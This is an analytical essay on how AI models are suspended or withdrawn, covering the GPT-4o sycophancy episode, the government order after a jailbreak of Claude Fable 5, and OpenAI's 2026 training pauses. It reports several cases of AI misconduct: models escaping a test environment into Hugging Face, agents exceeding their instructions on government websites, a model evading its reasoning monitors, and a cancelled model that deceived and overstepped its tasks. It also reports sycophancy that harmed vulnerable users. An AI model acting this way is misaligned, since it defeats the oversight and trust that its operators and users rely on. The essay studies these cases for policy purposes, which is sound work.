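After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, as grounds for blocking a launch. This would apply even if the evidence was testers' impressions, and even if user trials looked good. OpenAI also promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, add sycophancy tests to its release process, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and publish known limitations even for small updates.

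If this rule had been in force in April, the testers' unease could have been enough to stop the update. But the rule is only partly formal. It has no measurable threshold like those OpenAI has written for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI did not say who would make the decision, and nobody outside the company could enforce it. It also applies only to launches, so it does not specify when OpenAI must withdraw a model already in use. The promise is not evidence that OpenAI has since blocked a launch because of it.

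The commercial pressure to overrule testers continued. According to employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff in October 2025 that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal to increase daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. The people applying OpenAI's new rule therefore had a strong reason to favour a model that brought users back, though this does not mean the company broke the rule.

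### Users reverse a withdrawal

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT. Willison (2025) noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that OpenAI gave no notice, although software developers could still use the older models through its API, the interface that connects a model to other programs.

It is not clear how far this was a safety measure. One aim was to spare users a confusing menu by having GPT-5 choose the appropriate model for each question. But OpenAI had acknowledged days earlier that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. The change did move people to a safer model. GPT-5 was less validating, and a comparison by psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media found it better at detecting mental health problems.

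Many users did not want to switch to GPT-5. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quoted a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. On 8 August, Altman said GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers, and by 12 August all paying users had it again. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) linked the reversal to a loss of subscribers, which OpenAI had not faced in April.

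OpenAI restored the model without setting any condition related to harm for its return. Altman said the company would watch usage to decide how long to support it. Popularity is a poor test here because the warmth that drew people to GPT-4o seems to have been closely tied to the behaviour that endangered some of them. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of psychological safety across GPT models, reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional connection can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal. In that case, a deployment becomes harder to stop as it does more harm, and the people most at risk may campaign hardest to keep it.

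Attachment was only one reason for the protests. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #Keep4o from 6 to 14 August. About 27% expressed an emotional bond with the model, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. One user who ran a creative business called the sudden loss a huge blow. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they do not show how common attachment or dependence was among ChatGPT's users. Lai also found that anger at losing the choice of model was important in turning individual complaints into a collective protest, which suggests that OpenAI made the resistance worse by giving no warning.

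In September OpenAI tried a partial restriction. When a conversation became sensitive or emotional, ChatGPT could switch to another model, even if the user had selected GPT-4o. This kept GPT-4o available while limiting the use that seemed most dangerous. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) describes how the switching became a grievance for the Keep4o movement. In October, Altman publicly acknowledged that GPT-4o was harming some users but promised to keep it available to paying adults for the time being.

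### Retirement in 2026

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. This gave users 15 days' notice, although Altman had promised "plenty of notice" the previous August. OpenAI (2026) said that newer models now offered more warmth and more control over personality, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It did not mention safety as a reason. But according to a *Wall Street Journal* report republished by To Vima, officials said in internal meetings that they were retiring the model partly because they had found its potential for harm difficult to contain.

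The 0.1% figure understates the model's popularity. With 800 million users, it would mean 800,000 people a day. OpenAI had also restricted GPT-4o to customers paying at least $20 a month, who had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. If, for illustration, one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it.

More than 20,000 people signed petitions, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. The replacement models were better established, and fewer users still relied on GPT-4o. For some of those who did, the loss was serious. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the *Journal* that the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt, and a former family therapist warned that removing it could lead to suicides. It is impossible to tell from individual accounts whether the model helped more people than it harmed, but they are a reason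 to count the distress caused by withdrawing a model as a real harm and to prepare support for the people affected.

Legal pressure may also have influenced the decision. Shortly before the retirement, a California judge consolidated 13 lawsuits over suicides, mental breakdowns and other harm involving ChatGPT users. The plaintiffs' lawyers claimed credit for OpenAI's decision, though the company also had commercial reasons. State authorities became involved later, in June 2026, when 42 state attorneys general demanded records from OpenAI on sycophancy and other matters, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight states sued in October and cited sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulated users to keep them engaged. OpenAI had removed the model from ordinary ChatGPT conversations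 eight months earlier.

The withdrawal is incomplete. Business customers could use GPT-4o in their customised chatbots until 3 April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI removed the version closest to the one in ChatGPT from its API in February, but developers can still use two 2024 versions that predate the sycophantic updates. OpenAI plans to shut those down on 14 January 2027. It gave three months' notice, although its policy is to give at least six for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less.

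Some users are still trying to get GPT-4o back. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that in October 2026 a campaigner proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights so that it would no longer have to run the service itself. If OpenAI published the weights, it could not withdraw the model again.

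## Claude Fable 5, June 2026: a government order takes a model offline

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic wanted to keep both running, but within hours it switched them off for everyone. The public did not get Fable 5 back until 1 July. The department acted under export-control law, which mostly governs goods and technical information leaving the country. It had published no standard for what evidence would justify such an order or what Anthropic would have to do to end it.

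### From release to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model, which is better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Fable 5, the version for general use, had safeguards that included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking attempts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive work.

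The government knew the release was coming. US and British government testers had taken part in thousands of hours of attempts to defeat Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A source close to Anthropic said the company had told officials the launch date several times and nobody objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

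Two days after the launch, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Times in the table are in Washington time.

| When | What happened |
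|---|---|
| Tuesday 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Thursday 11 June | Amazon reports the jailbreak to senior officials |
| Friday 12 June, early | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, by their account |
| 1 p.m. | Officials telephone and give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, by a company source's account |
| 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's directive arrives |
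| About 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| 26 June | The department lets more than 100 US institutions use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

Officials had set Anthropic a 90-minute deadline by telephone, and Anthropic let it pass. The directive arrived almost three hours after the deadline and took effect immediately.

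The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. But *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source familiar with Anthropic who said nobody had mentioned a national security threat before the 90-minute demand. Both accounts could be partly true if officials asked for a withdrawal without explaining why. Either way, the government tried persuasion first, as California's DMV had with Cruise. Unlike Cruise, which gave way, Anthropic held out until it received an order.

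### Why everyone lost access

The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic needed a licence before sending either model to any other country or giving any "foreign person" access, wherever that person was. The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. The directive did not mention American users in the United States. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), a Bloomberg story, quotes the letter, in which Lutnick also threatened criminal and civil penalties.

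Anthropic could not obey this order and keep serving Americans, because it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, since a French citizen working in Chicago counted as a foreign person. Many people also reach a model through another company's software, where Anthropic cannot see who is typing. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned customers in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that a foreign employee might be using the model through a coding tool or an automated agent without anyone having planned it.

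Lutnick may have intended a complete shutdown. When Amodei heard about the ban on foreign use, he reportedly told Lutnick that Anthropic would be unable to offer the model at all, and Lutnick replied, "That's the point." This account should be treated with some caution because it comes from a reporter's post reproduced on the website Backlist. If it is accurate, the nationality restriction was mainly a legal way to force a shutdown that the department could not order directly under export-control law, which gives it no general power to stop Americans from using an American product at home.

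A few weeks' notice might have allowed a narrower restriction. Anthropic could have asked business customers to certify their users, or restored access for verified Americans first. Because it had no notice and faced the threat of prosecution, its only safe option was to turn both models off. It could do that in an evening because it controlled access to them.

Customers could switch to older models such as Claude Opus 4.8, which limited the damage, and few people had probably come to depend on Fable 5 in three days. But some companies had set their software to adopt the newest model automatically, and organisations using Mythos 5 to find and repair their own weaknesses lost access to it too. Politicians in Europe took the shutdown as a broader warning about relying on American suppliers. Nolan reports that Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned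 that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

Amazon's researchers had bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic accepted that the technique worked but argued that it gave an attacker nothing new. In its tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, at least eight, could produce the same demonstration.

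This comparison affects H, the harm that the shutdown could have prevented. An attacker who loses Fable 5 and gets the same help from GPT-5.5 is no worse off, so on Anthropic's evidence H was close to zero for this jailbreak. C was the cost of withdrawing a product that Anthropic said was deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

Anthropic was defending its own product, but some outsiders agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response was far out of line with the report's contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. It is not clear how many of them had seen the report, so Moussouris's opinion carries more weight.

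The government has disclosed much less. Reuters, citing a copy of the letter, reported that Lutnick feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). The regulation requires him to identify that risk, but he gave no facts to support it. Semafor's sources said officials suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had. Anthropic said the White House never raised this suspicion with the company. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026), but he did not describe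 the evaluation.

Officials also had an argument that did not depend on the Amazon jailbreak being serious. Both sides accepted that the model underneath Fable 5 was unusually good at hacking, and only the safeguards kept that ability from the public. Anthropic had written that someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. A minor bypass two days after launch could reasonably make officials think a major one would come sooner. One official told Axios that the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026).

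This is a better argument than the one about the jailbreak itself, but it applied equally on 9 June, when the government let the release go ahead. It also depends on Fable's safeguards being weak. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards in place on the day of the order. The public evidence therefore points towards a false stop, though the government may hold classified evidence that would change this.

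Officials also had to explain why they had restricted only Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told the Treasury Secretary he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's leading models. An administration official told Axios that no other model on the market reached the level of Mythos. Critics suspected retaliation, since Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court over its refusal to allow certain military uses. Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the restrictions.

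### Is using a model online an export?

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown analysed in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, a regulation, lets BIS tell a particular company that it needs a licence, if there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

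BIS does this through an "is-informed" letter, which is private, needs no public consultation and takes effect immediately. It has often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Those letters concerned particular buyers, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person.

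Whether the law covers Fable 5 depends on what Anthropic is said to be exporting. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, law professor Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes three possibilities.

- **The weights.** These are the clearest case, because they are the technology itself. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But Fable's users never receive the weights, so this would justify restricting only some of Anthropic's foreign staff.
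- **The answers.** The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, and an answer that helped someone build a hacking tool might qualify. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not identify any such answers or items.
- **Access to the running model.** The order depends on this theory, and it is the hardest to defend. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. That advice was still on its website in June 2026. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS power over remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had it.

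The government could reply that access can amount to possession. A foreign company can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation, and Anthropic has complained that Chinese companies do this. The Harvard essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. Software comes as source code, which programmers can read, and object code, which computers run. A determined engineer can work backwards from object code to source code, yet the regulations exclude object code from the deemed export rule. If the possibility of reverse engineering does not make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot's answer one.

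Rozenshtein called the legal authority plausible, but he wrote before Bloomberg published the letter. Later analyses were more doubtful. The department's claim of authority over foreign employees who handle the weights seems sound, but its claim over ordinary users seems weak.

In practice, a weak legal claim was enough to take the model offline, because a company that ignores an export order risks prosecution and a court may take months to decide whether the order was lawful. Anthropic complied the same evening and negotiated. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive, and the department lifted the controls a week later.

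### Questions from Congress

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). Several covered matters that a formal arrangement would have settled beforehand. The members asked what evidence supported the finding of military risk, whether other models had the same capability, and whether the department had tested those models to the same standard. They also asked what criteria would end the restriction, how long a decision would take, and who would make it.

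The members also asked whether the department had held the interagency consultation and given the public notice that the 2018 Act requires before it identifies an emerging technology for control. At the July hearing Kessler confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said that an is-informed letter did not require one. Kessler may be right about the regulation, but this does not explain how the department met the requirements of the Act, its other source of authority.

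### An executive order that disclaims licensing

Ten days before the directive, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which set up a voluntary alternative. The order gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

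Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in *The Fable Fiasco* that the directive was the preclearance regime the order had disclaimed. The effect on Anthropic was certainly similar, but the directive does not legally conflict with the disclaimer, because the disclaimer limits only section 3, section 5 leaves agencies' existing powers alone, and Lutnick was using a power from 2018.

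The voluntary scheme was also unfinished, as the agencies had until 1 August to design it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the order did not define a covered frontier model. When Amazon called on 11 June, there was no agreed test to apply to Fable 5. Anthropic had still done much of what the order envisaged, giving the government an early look at the model and working with it to reduce the risks. The law firm HSF Kramer, in *License to Model* (2026), asked how voluntary such a review can be when export controls may follow anyway. A company that expects export controls even after cooperating may show the government less.

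### The terms of return

In his first letter, Lutnick explained how to apply for a licence but set no conditions for lifting the requirement, which was to last "until further notice". Officials gave different accounts of what would be enough to lift it. On the first night, one said the government had to strengthen its own systems. Later, officials told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns, according to Fortune (2026).

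Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards. In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list covered more than 100 institutions and that the letter did not mention Fable 5. The department was controlling the risk by choosing who could use the model. It could not do that for a product open to the public, so Fable's return depended on better safeguards.

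Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the technique in Amazon's report, and it blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not publish how many more.

An attacker who can keep trying may get past a safeguard that blocks 99% of attempts. If exactly 99% of attempts failed and each was independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of getting through at least once. But real attempts are not independent, Anthropic monitors for misuse, and it expects the few answers that get through to be too vague to help an attacker. The 99% figure covers only one technique, so it does not measure how well Fable 5 would resist a new one.

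Anthropic made four commitments as well:

1. It will give the government early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
2. It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks, tell the government about them and share the new safeguards for testing.
3. It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
4. It will work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry.

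Only the second has much to do with the problem Amazon reported. The others mostly give the government a larger role in future releases. Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June but reserved the right to reconsider them if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments, according to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, a Reuters report carried by techpartner.news. The executive order makes early access optional for other developers, but Anthropic could now lose permission again if it refuses to provide it.

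The shutdown lasted about 18 days, even though the condition for return was vague. Cruise received a much clearer list of requirements from the DMV and never regained its permit, so a vague condition does not necessarily mean a long suspension. Anthropic and the government both wanted a quick settlement. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a long ban could have damaged confidence in the whole American AI industry. A smaller company with less to offer in negotiations might have waited much longer.

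### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic argued that if any narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no company could release a model, because every known safeguard has weaknesses. The government had not said how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify a recall. Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting a severity scale that could provide this threshold. The first version scores a jailbreak on four criteria.

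| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | It greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | It works only for narrow purposes | It works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | Anyone can find it online |

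By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first two criteria. An agreed scale would at least have made clear what the two sides were disputing on 12 June. Officials could then have accepted Anthropic's comparison with other models, or produced a test showing that Fable 5 went further.

The draft is not yet a working trigger for suspending a model. Anthropic did not explain how to combine the four scores, who would assign them or what total would justify suspension. It commits only to start introducing preliminary defences as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class. Its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. The EU and Californian reporting rules have the same weakness.

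Because the scale measures capability gain against other available tools, the same jailbreak scores lower as rival models improve, even though it helps an attacker just as much as before. That makes sense when deciding whether to withdraw one model, because withdrawing it would achieve little if attackers could use others. But if every company's models became equally dangerous, no jailbreak of any of them would score highly, and the scale would not reflect the threat from the industry as a whole.

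### GPT-5.6 and the request that replaced an order

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a short list of partners approved by the government. OpenAI had shown officials what the model could do, and the officials had asked for a limited release. OpenAI called this a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. The general release followed on 9 July.

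For most people the effect was similar to that of the Fable 5 directive, because they could not use a finished model for 13 days. But nobody lost a service they already had, and no customer had to rewrite software overnight. Holding back a model before release therefore keeps C low, so weaker evidence can justify it.

The informal route has the disadvantage of being harder for outsiders to challenge. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic cited statutes, so lawyers could examine it and a customer could challenge it in court. OpenAI had agreed to a request, so outsiders had no order to contest and no published reason to assess. The request also came two weeks after the government had shown what it might do to a company that refused. When a congressman asked in July how the government could make the next company cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit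 the dissemination of the models".

### Proposals to write the power into law

Almost everyone involved said they wanted clearer rules. Anthropic had objected to how the government used its power, but it supported giving the government authority to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process. Rozenshtein wanted Congress to create such a process, with meaningful standards. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, stressed the lack of proportionate remedies. Export controls did allow milder restrictions, as the partial return of Mythos 5 showed, but the department used them only after two weeks of complete shutdown.

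Each of the proposals discussed that summer would fill only part of the gap. The Remote Access Security Act would settle whether BIS can control the use of a model over the internet, but that authority alone would not determine how much evidence an order needs or when it must end. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could use an existing category for newly restricted technologies to publish the technical characteristics that make a model subject to control. Developers would then know beforehand whether a model was likely to need a licence. The voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 could provide a common test, but companies could decline to take part.

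Kessler told the House committee that he expected more rules on the release of advanced models and named the executive order as the current framework. He also said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

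## OpenAI, August and September 2026: a company pauses its own training

In August and September 2026 OpenAI announced two pauses in its own training and then cancelled the launch of a new model. No regulator ordered these steps. When OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update in 2025, it had no written trigger for doing so. This time it had a safety framework meant for such a situation, though the framework explains only part of what the company did. Most of the decisions concerned models in training rather than products, but OpenAI had learned that summer that a model can harm outsiders before anyone sells it.

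### Capability levels and the safeguards they require

In a company safety framework, an AI developer sets out which abilities it would consider dangerous in a model, how it will test for them, and what precautions it will take if a model has them. OpenAI published its first in December 2023. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It did not cover flattery of the kind that GPT-4o produced.

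Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and one at the Critical level could open a new route.

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of valuable software flaws | Secure the model during development, guard against misuse before outside release, and guard against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use |
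| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack from a general goal | Halt development until a Critical standard exists, and have sufficient safeguards both during development and before release |

Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the Critical level requires the company to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". Read literally, this would let OpenAI end the halt just by writing the standard. A separate passage requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, but OpenAI did not define how much risk may remain. In April 2025 OpenAI had no Critical model and expected to update the framework before it had one.

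The decision starts with automated tests that have threshold scores set in advance. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI staff, which can ask for deeper testing before it judges all the evidence together and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a delegate makes the decision, appoints the group's members and can act without waiting for them. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

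This is much more formal than the launch rule OpenAI adopted after GPT-4o, because it specifies the triggering condition, the consequence and the person who decides. But OpenAI still judges whether its own model has met that condition. California's SB 53 adds some outside enforcement by requiring the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish, with civil penalties if they don't. A developer may still rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and explains the change.

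### August: a model that might be Critical

In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. It reviewed each kind of work before restarting it. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety.

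On 6 August, OpenAI concluded from tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, an unreleased model that the company said had no part in the July incident. The next day, it announced stricter security for Astra in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused only the internal work on the model that did not yet meet the new requirements.

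OpenAI gave a fuller account on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company still had its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it trained and tested at a smaller scale. Many Astra projects were also waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI was moving safety research first.

The company had also written a new rule for stopping work in progress. Automated monitors check for signs such as unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards, and should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting one. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, it goes immediately to the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

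Under this rule, training stops when there is doubt, which is reasonable because pausing one run for a few hours costs far less than withdrawing a product. The monitoring itself is expensive, and OpenAI estimated that it adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models.

### GPT-6 Astra goes on sale

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, but kept some smaller experiments on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI also said in the announcement that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release.

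OpenAI reported that Astra itself refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests from testers trying to get around the safeguards, compared with 59% for the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test, based on the July incident, that tempted a model to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. Sol attempted the attack in 56% of trials without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

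These results support the claim that Astra behaved better than Sol. They are weaker evidence that Astra was safe enough to release, because a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. OpenAI also designed and ran the tests and judged the results itself, though it used outside testers to attack the safeguards.

OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after it first said the model might be Critical. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got access first, and paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were due to follow within days. OpenAI limited access to the most powerful hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

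OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, also disclosed a weakness in the company's monitors, which rely partly on the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Astra was better than Sol at controlling this text and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall, so this was mainly a warning about later models. But the new rule for pausing work depends on the monitors raising an alert, and a model that can hide its intentions may never trigger one.

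### September: a second pause and a cancelled launch

On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites that summer. Hours later it paused training again, according to *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story published by KQED. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again in future.

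TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reported that the suspension also covered evaluations and any runs of the most capable models with tools. OpenAI linked the pause to an internal incident on 20 September. A person acknowledged the monitoring system's alert within about 18 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and someone had to end the run by hand about two and a half hours later.

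Before resuming work, OpenAI required itself to confirm that its fixes worked and to complete more adversarial testing, in which people or models try to defeat the safeguards. It planned a new run with better alignment training and would not resume training the model involved in the incident.

On Monday 28 September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, and the company confirmed this the same day. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), which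 makes these faults more serious.

Cancelling the launch affected customers little, since nobody had started to depend on GPT-6.1 Astra and the earlier GPT-6 Astra was still on sale. OpenAI was also extending the use of GPT-6 Astra. On 29 September it added information on "dots", a line of always-on agents powered by the model, to the model's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. The pause therefore restricted OpenAI's research much more than its sales. This may be defensible, because GPT-6 Astra had passed a release review and OpenAI monitored how the model used tools. But it makes the September pause poor evidence of how OpenAI would treat a product it was already earning money from.

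### The return to work

OpenAI published a date for the August restart and explained what had changed beforehand, which makes it easier to follow than the restart after September. The public signs of a return to normal after the second pause are mostly product releases. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 26 October, covers a different model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and includes tests of whether it deceives users. On 9 November OpenAI introduced Control Room, which its *Safety* news page describes as a way to track and stop AI workloads. GPT-6.2 Astra followed, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November.

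OpenAI had a new leading model ready less than eight weeks after the pause began. The launch does not establish when training resumed, because the company could have done much of the work on GPT-6.2 before 25 September. It also does not prove that OpenAI had met its own conditions for resuming. OpenAI set those conditions, tested its own fixes and decided whether the results were good enough, whereas Cruise had to satisfy California's Department of Motor Vehicles before its cars could drive themselves again.

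### What the framework required and what management chose

The framework obliged OpenAI to take some of these steps, but left most of the detail to management.

| Decision | What the framework required | What management chose |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause after the July incident | A review of safeguards that were not working as expected | To stop training, and for how long |
| Limits on Astra from 7 August | Extra safeguards during development for a model that had reached Critical or was forecast to | To act before confirming the level, and to let compliant work continue |
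| Delay to the largest run | The same safeguards, if OpenAI forecast that later versions of Astra would be Critical | What evidence was enough to restart |
| Release of GPT-6 Astra | Safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk | To accept the remaining risk, and to release in stages |
| Cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra | Protection against misaligned behaviour, which could include monitoring or restricted access to tools | To cancel the launch instead of relying on those protections |
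| Second pause | A review, as in July | To stop work, how widely, and on what terms to resume |

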